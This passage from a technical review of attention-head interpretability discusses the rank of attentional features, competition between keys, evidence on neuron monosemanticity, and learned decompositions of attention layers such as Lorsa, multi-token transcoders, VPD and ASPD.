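| Jones | 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Sally | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The rank-2 head attends almost entirely to "Sue", the only name with both properties. The rank-1 heads split half of their combined attention between "Jones" and "Sally", although their scores sum exactly to those of the rank-2 head. A single rank-1 head could favour "Sue" by responding to both properties at once, but then it could not distinguish "Jones" from "Sally" when the query contained only "Mary".

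Nobody knows the typical rank of an attentional feature. Luger and colleagues think most might fit into rank 2 to 6, roughly the range in which researchers have already interpreted features. Some might need a rank close to $d_{\text{head}}$, which would make them hard to plot or reason about. In the heads that Lee and colleagues saw matching objects to boxes, the objects alone usually needed a rank above 6.

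Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division on the output side. A skip-trigram needs only one output dimension because it always promotes the same token, whereas copying arbitrary tokens needs many. They therefore expected many narrow behaviours and a few broad ones. But when they grouped the units of their substitute layer by which heads the units used, the group sizes followed a smooth power law. This suggests a continuum, so there may be no typical rank.

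Luger and colleagues would like someone to work out in full one high-rank example of a head that seems monosemantic and free of superposition, with a description that holds across ordinary text. The answer-selection head is a candidate, but they are "nowhere near" a complete description of it and don't know whether it involves superposition.

### Competition between keys

Head 1 in the skip-trigram model attends to the current token only when 0 is absent. Attributions for single pairs of tokens can't reveal this kind of priority rule. Luger and colleagues don't know how often real heads use the softmax to set priorities like this, or whether it is a fundamental part of attention.

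Such priorities also limit how one can divide a head. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 8, token B a score of 4 and an attention sink a score of 0. B gets 98% of the attention when A is absent and 2% when A is present. If we split the head into one unit for A and another for B, each with its own softmax, the unit for B gives B 98% whether or not A is present. The split would look correct on every text that contains only one of the tokens, so a test needs texts that contain both.

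### The case for neurons

The plan to look for attentional features assumes that a transformer's built-in parts are poor units and that learned ones are better. In late 2026, several researchers challenged this assumption for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a neuron's apparently unrelated roles usually develop from one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

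Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one role.

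Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, but the descriptions also allowed a model to simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

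The work most relevant to the comparison with heads is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program. It looked at what neurons write as well as when they are active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

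Luger and colleagues argue that a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to show which of its meanings applies. The "John" neuron doesn't, because its output is useful in the same way both times, and this weakens part of their contrast between neurons and heads. But the geometric difference remains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector, which is why they can interpret it by that vector. A head has no such vector, and the line-width head would look polysemantic even by their approach, since its outputs for years, long words and newlines form separate clusters.

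Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, goes further and doubts that well-trained transformers have superposition in their neurons, because she thinks it would create too much interference. She also points out that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which she helped to develop, found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, the idea of attention superposition was inspired by something that well-trained transformers don't have. She does expect this kind of compression in the residual stream, which every head reads from and writes to.

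None of these results is about attention heads. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as a unit inside an MLP layer. Cammarata makes the broader claim that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks, but the 90% estimate covers only neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom also work at Goodfire, list attention heads among the parts that don't always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. Researchers could extend the case to heads by repeating the description test that Tigges and colleagues used. They would have to describe both where a head attends and what it writes, then check whether a model could use the description to restore the head's effect after ablation.

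## Learned decompositions of attention layers

Describing a head well is of limited use if heads are the wrong unit of analysis, so several teams have trained models to find better units. Each method produces many small units, only a few of which are active at any token. The methods differ mainly in where their attention patterns come from.

| Method | What it learns | Source of the attention patterns |
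|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention output | Features of what the heads have gathered | The model's own heads, before the autoencoder reads anything |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features that move from key token to query token | A fixed mixture of the model's own patterns for each feature |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | Thousands of small heads | New query and key weights, which groups of units share |
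| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Pieces of the model's weight matrices | The model's own query and key weights, split into pieces |

### Units that use the model's own patterns

The autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues used for their survey of GPT-2 small read the heads' outputs after attention has taken place. They use between 3 and 21 features per token on average, depending on the layer. To find out how much the reconstruction misses, the researchers put it into the model in place of the real output and measured

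$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's prediction error and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the error with the layer's output set to zero. The layers of GPT-2 small scored between 76% and 99%. One layer of Gemma 2B scored 75% and needed 90 features per token. This is a generous scale, because deleting a whole layer's output can do a lot of damage, and a reconstruction only has to do better than that.

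One feature in a small two-layer model is active when "board" is about to repeat. In "blackboard: shared black", it is active on the second "black". The researchers wrote a simple rule to identify such cases and compared it with the feature on a million tokens. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule. The feature missed 68 cases that fitted the rule, but the researchers read them and judged that "board" was not a sensible next word.

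An autoencoder feature can also show which earlier tokens it came from. If $w_{i,h}$ is the part of feature $i$'s encoder that reads head $h$, the input to the feature (apart from a constant) is

$$\sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A^{h}_{qk}\; w_{i,h} \cdot W_V^{h} x_k$$

so each key token has its own term. The shares $A^h_{qk}$ are fixed numbers here, as in OV attribution, so the feature can't explain why the heads attended to those tokens.

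Jermyn and colleagues found two further drawbacks. An autoencoder feature has no fixed connection to particular heads, since different heads can supply it in different texts. A researcher also sees only the query token where the feature ends up. Their multi-token transcoder, the substitute layer they used to look for attention superposition, shows both ends. An encoder computes feature activations at every key token, an attention step moves them, and a decoder turns them into an output at the query token. Each feature has its own attention pattern,

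$$P_i = m_{i,0}\, I + \sum_h m_{i,h}\, A^h$$

where $A^h$ is the pattern of the model's head $h$, $I$ leaves information where it is, and training sets the numbers $m_{i,h}$. Suppose two heads give "Sally" shares of 0.6 and 0.2, and a feature has the numbers 1 and −0.5 for these heads. The feature then gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found that many features had clear attention patterns. One feature attends to things that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another follows negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse, and its sign changes at the reversal. A common type attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, but the researchers don't know why. They asked readers to treat these results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

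They also trained an autoencoder on the value vectors (the $W_V x_k$) of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same accuracy. Some of what attention layers represent therefore seems to extend over several layers, and decomposing each layer separately would count it more than once.

### Learning new patterns

A method can explain why a unit attends where it does only if it learns its own queries and keys. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a wide replacement layer with many simple heads. Some heads did induction or implemented a single skip-trigram, but the results stayed messy and the researchers could not get the training to work well.

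He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made a similar idea work by simplifying the output side. Each head in their method, Lorsa, reads one direction $w_v$ at the key tokens and writes one direction $w_o$ at the query token. Its activation is a single number,

$$z_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\; w_v \cdot x_k$$

and the layer's output is the sum of $z_q\, w_o$ over the units with the largest activations. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 of them write at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 write.

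The query and key side is less simple. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave a unit fewer query and key dimensions than an original head has, so they kept the full number. To save parameters, they shared query and key weights across groups of 64 units (128 in Llama). Jermyn and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to rebuild attention scores from rank-1 pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. They suspected that rank-1 pairs might be inadequate. Both results are consistent with the concern that attentional features have a high rank, though either could also come from imperfect training.

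The new patterns improved accuracy only slightly. In one comparison, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it used the original heads' query and key weights, and 11.3% when it learned its own from scratch.

Lorsa's units are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each sampled unit and then used the description to predict where the unit was active or which tokens it drew on. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia 160M, Lorsa did significantly better than autoencoders in six and worse in three.

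Some units divide a task in ways people might not expect. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three units move information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit's output in Pythia 160M. About half the units needed one head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. These figures come from the paper's appendix and don't match its main text, which says that only about 25% of units are spread over several heads. By this measure, a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as spread out. A unit divided evenly between heads is not necessarily an example of attention superposition either. For example,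 an induction unit for the word "you" comes almost equally from two heads, but both are recognisable induction heads by themselves.

Lorsa has other problems. Most of its units are never active. Because units share query and key weights, it is unclear whether they can be understood separately. In early attempts, the researchers failed to find units that work together through Q- or K-composition.

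### One direction per unit

Luger and colleagues point out that attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa share a weakness because each of their units writes in only one direction. This restriction does help separate a head's unrelated behaviours, which usually write in different directions. It also suits a behaviour spread over several heads, because the heads' contributions add up to one direction. But copying needs many output directions, so these methods must split a copying head into many units, even though those units all follow the same rule.

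Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like the one for "board", each for a different token. Lorsa has separate induction units for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations and for Italian text. Someone who went through these units one by one would get a long list of things the model can copy, but might miss that copying is a single operation. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", would be split up in the same way.

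Units that attend alike could be grouped back together. Jermyn and colleagues saw that many induction features formed clear clusters because their values of $m_{i,h}$ were nearly identical. In Lorsa, units that share query and key weights often do related things, but the units in some groups have no obvious connection. Jermyn and colleagues also suggested giving features different numbers of output dimensions, like heads of different sizes.

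### Splitting the weights

The methods so far train new parts to imitate a layer, and the new parts may reach the same output by a different route. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the model's own weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

where a piece reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. There are endless ways to write a matrix like this. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few pieces at each token and can do without the rest:

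1. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. VPD multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.
3. VPD chooses some of these numbers at random. It chooses others adversarially, by searching for the combination that changes the model's predictions most.
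4. Training adjusts the pieces and the second network so that the predictions change as little as possible, while penalising high importances and pieces that the model needs often.

The adversarial search detects pieces that only seem unnecessary. If one piece adds 3 to the output along some direction and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removes all "unimportant" pieces together could treat both as unimportant. The search would find that removing only one changes the output by 3. VPD therefore has to count both pieces as important or divide the matrix differently.

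The same requirement makes VPD less likely to learn a narrow piece for every context. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it up to eight times as much capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features rose almost in proportion to capacity.

The test model, trained on part of the Pile, has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each. VPD split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these were ever in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place, compared with 2.71 for the original model, and rose to 2.99 when the researchers scaled each piece by its importance. The original model reached that loss after 9% of its training, so the important pieces leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

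The pieces are also only partly robust to adversarial ablation. After a 20-step search, the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but don't know how much is enough. They don't seek robustness against every possible search, because an adversary could combine many tiny side effects that never matter in practice.

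### Three behaviours in one layer

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at attention layer 1, the second of the four. VPD found 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces in use there. The query matrix contains the weights of all six heads stacked together, so a single piece can write to the queries of every head. In head $h$, query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$ together add

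$$(v_c \cdot x_q)\;\big(u_c^{h} \cdot R_{q-k}\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_k)$$

to the dot product of query and key, where $u_c^h$ is the part of the piece that belongs to head $h$ and $R_{q-k}$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The first and last factors are the same in all heads. Only the middle one varies, so it shows how strongly each head uses the pair and at what distance. In an invented case where the outer factors are 2 and 3, a middle factor of 0.5 in one head adds 3 to its dot product, while a factor of 0.1 in another head adds 0.6.

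Head 1 is this layer's previous-token head by the usual measure, with about 60% of its attention going to the token just before. Several other heads also attend to that token to some extent. The largest query piece and the largest key piece seem to explain this behaviour in all of these heads. The model needs the query piece at 96.7% of tokens and the key piece at 99.8%, and together they favour nearby tokens in several heads. When the researchers ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no noticeable difference. The heads mostly seem to read and write different information, which might let the layer move more information from the previous token than one head could, but the researchers call this evidence weak.

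The ablation shows that one piece of the query matrix matters in several heads, but it is weaker evidence that the heads perform one joint computation. If each head has its own constant preference for recent tokens, all six preferences can depend on the same direction in the residual stream, which is present at nearly every token. A single rank-1 piece can then represent all six preferences, and VPD is designed to use few pieces, which favours merging them. The ablated piece also contributes to other behaviours.

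**Syntax boundaries.** One of these behaviours combines the same query piece with a different key piece. The model needs this key piece at 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, along with a few common words such as "the" and "and". The pair favours tokens further back. Head 4 can attend to boundaries a long way back, heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens away, and head 2 attends weakly to very recent ones. This could help the model close a bracket or continue a list in the same format. More than a dozen value pieces tend to be important when this key piece is, so VPD also splits up the content that attention moves, without needing a new attention pattern for each part. The evidence for this behaviour comes from the weights and from attention on example texts, but there is no ablation like the one for previous tokens.

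**"There is" and "it is".** A second query piece responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "appeared". It also responds to "she is", but it usually affects the model's predictions only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because it needs a matching key piece. One such key piece responds to "it", and another responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". English uses these words to introduce things ("there is a problem") or as empty subjects ("it is unusual"), and different text tends to follow in each case.

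The match is crude. A verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and the piece for "it" doesn't distinguish "it is unusual" from "it is mine". Most of this behaviour occurs in head 3, some in head 5, and almost none in the other heads.

### Is this attention superposition?

Luger and colleagues' criterion requires the behaviour to be hard to interpret in any single head. The previous-token behaviour fails this criterion, because anyone looking at head 1 alone would have recognised it. The "there is" behaviour is mostly in one head, so it is also a poor candidate. The syntax-boundary behaviour is the best candidate of the three. Bushnaq and colleagues found it less clear in head 3, and in several heads it competes with other reasons to attend. But head 4's long-range attention to punctuation is visible in its ordinary attention pattern. A fair test would show people the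 six heads one at a time, without the decomposition, and ask them what each head does.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have found superposition either. They use the term only when a layer spreads computations across a smaller number of heads, which they say might not happen in general. Their results show only that a single part of the weights can control attention in several heads of a small model. The four heads in the HeadVis study come from a far more capable model, and its computations may not be spread across heads in the same way.

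Bushnaq and colleagues thank three of the HeadVis researchers (Joshua Batson, Thomas Conerly and Harish Kamath) for detailed technical discussions. They also say that the earlier attribution study by Kamath and colleagues did not find a way to divide attention layers into units that may span several heads. The only existing decompositions that Luger and colleagues discuss are autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa. They published a month after the VPD paper and still wrote that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition, which suggests that they did not count the VPD results as one.

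### Larger models and familiar heads

VPD may not work as well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three models. ASPD also splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces, but it pairs each piece with a feature of the model's activations and uses the piece only when that feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD evaluates them by the model's final predictions.

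For the comparison, a language model received four texts on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Matrix | VPD | VPD also trained on the matrix's output | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP layer | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP layer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention output matrix | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

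On the Qwen matrix, the only one from an attention layer, a plain transcoder scored 0.60, about as good as ASPD, so most of the improvement there probably comes from the activation features both methods use. Removing ASPD's pieces also had more selective effects than removing VPD's. When Cao and colleagues removed the ASPD pieces most relevant to a chosen feature in Qwen, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD the figure was 0.9, no better than chance.

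These results come from the developers of a competing method, and another team might tune VPD to perform better. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding this requirement to a related method and found that it generally made the results worse. But without it, there is less reason to expect explanations of separate texts to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

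Cao and colleagues then split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and looked at heads that earlier researchers had identified with sentences about John and Mary. In an induction head, they found a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Another head, which helps later heads avoid the name that occurs twice, receives information from this induction head and from one that detects repeated words. Removing one pair of pieces from its weights greatly reduced its usual attention. The decomposition was sometimes too coarse. The induction head needs information about whether a token came after "John" in particular, but the piece only represented "after a name".

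*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* splits a head's weights without any training. It applies singular value decomposition, which ACC++ also uses, to both the QK and the OV circuit. The researchers had a language model label the three strongest directions of each kind in every head of Llama 3.2 1B. One head in layer 11 has a query direction for festivals such as Christmas, a key direction for months and holidays, and a value direction for Halloween and pumpkin spice. It attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and deleting the matching pair of query and key directions weakened this attention. Other directions in the same head concern places, so a single label for the head would have been misleading.

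Many directions got labels that failed completely when the researchers tested them. The researchers also warn that a high score proves little, because automatic labelling can produce plausible labels even for random directions. Singular vectors are also limited because those of one matrix must all be perpendicular, while a model's features can overlap. The method treats each head separately, so it can't discover a behaviour that several heads share.

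As a more informative test, Luger and colleagues proposed applying learned decompositions to a few early-layer heads that people already understand through HeadVis. The GPT-2 study comes close, but researchers understand its heads mainly from one kind of sentence, so a unit that does something unrelated would be hard to judge. The line-width head would be a better subject. A good decomposition of it should have separate units for years, long words and line breaks, and the unit for years should stop responding after 1986. Since the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are private, researchers outside Anthropic would first have to find a similar head in an open model.
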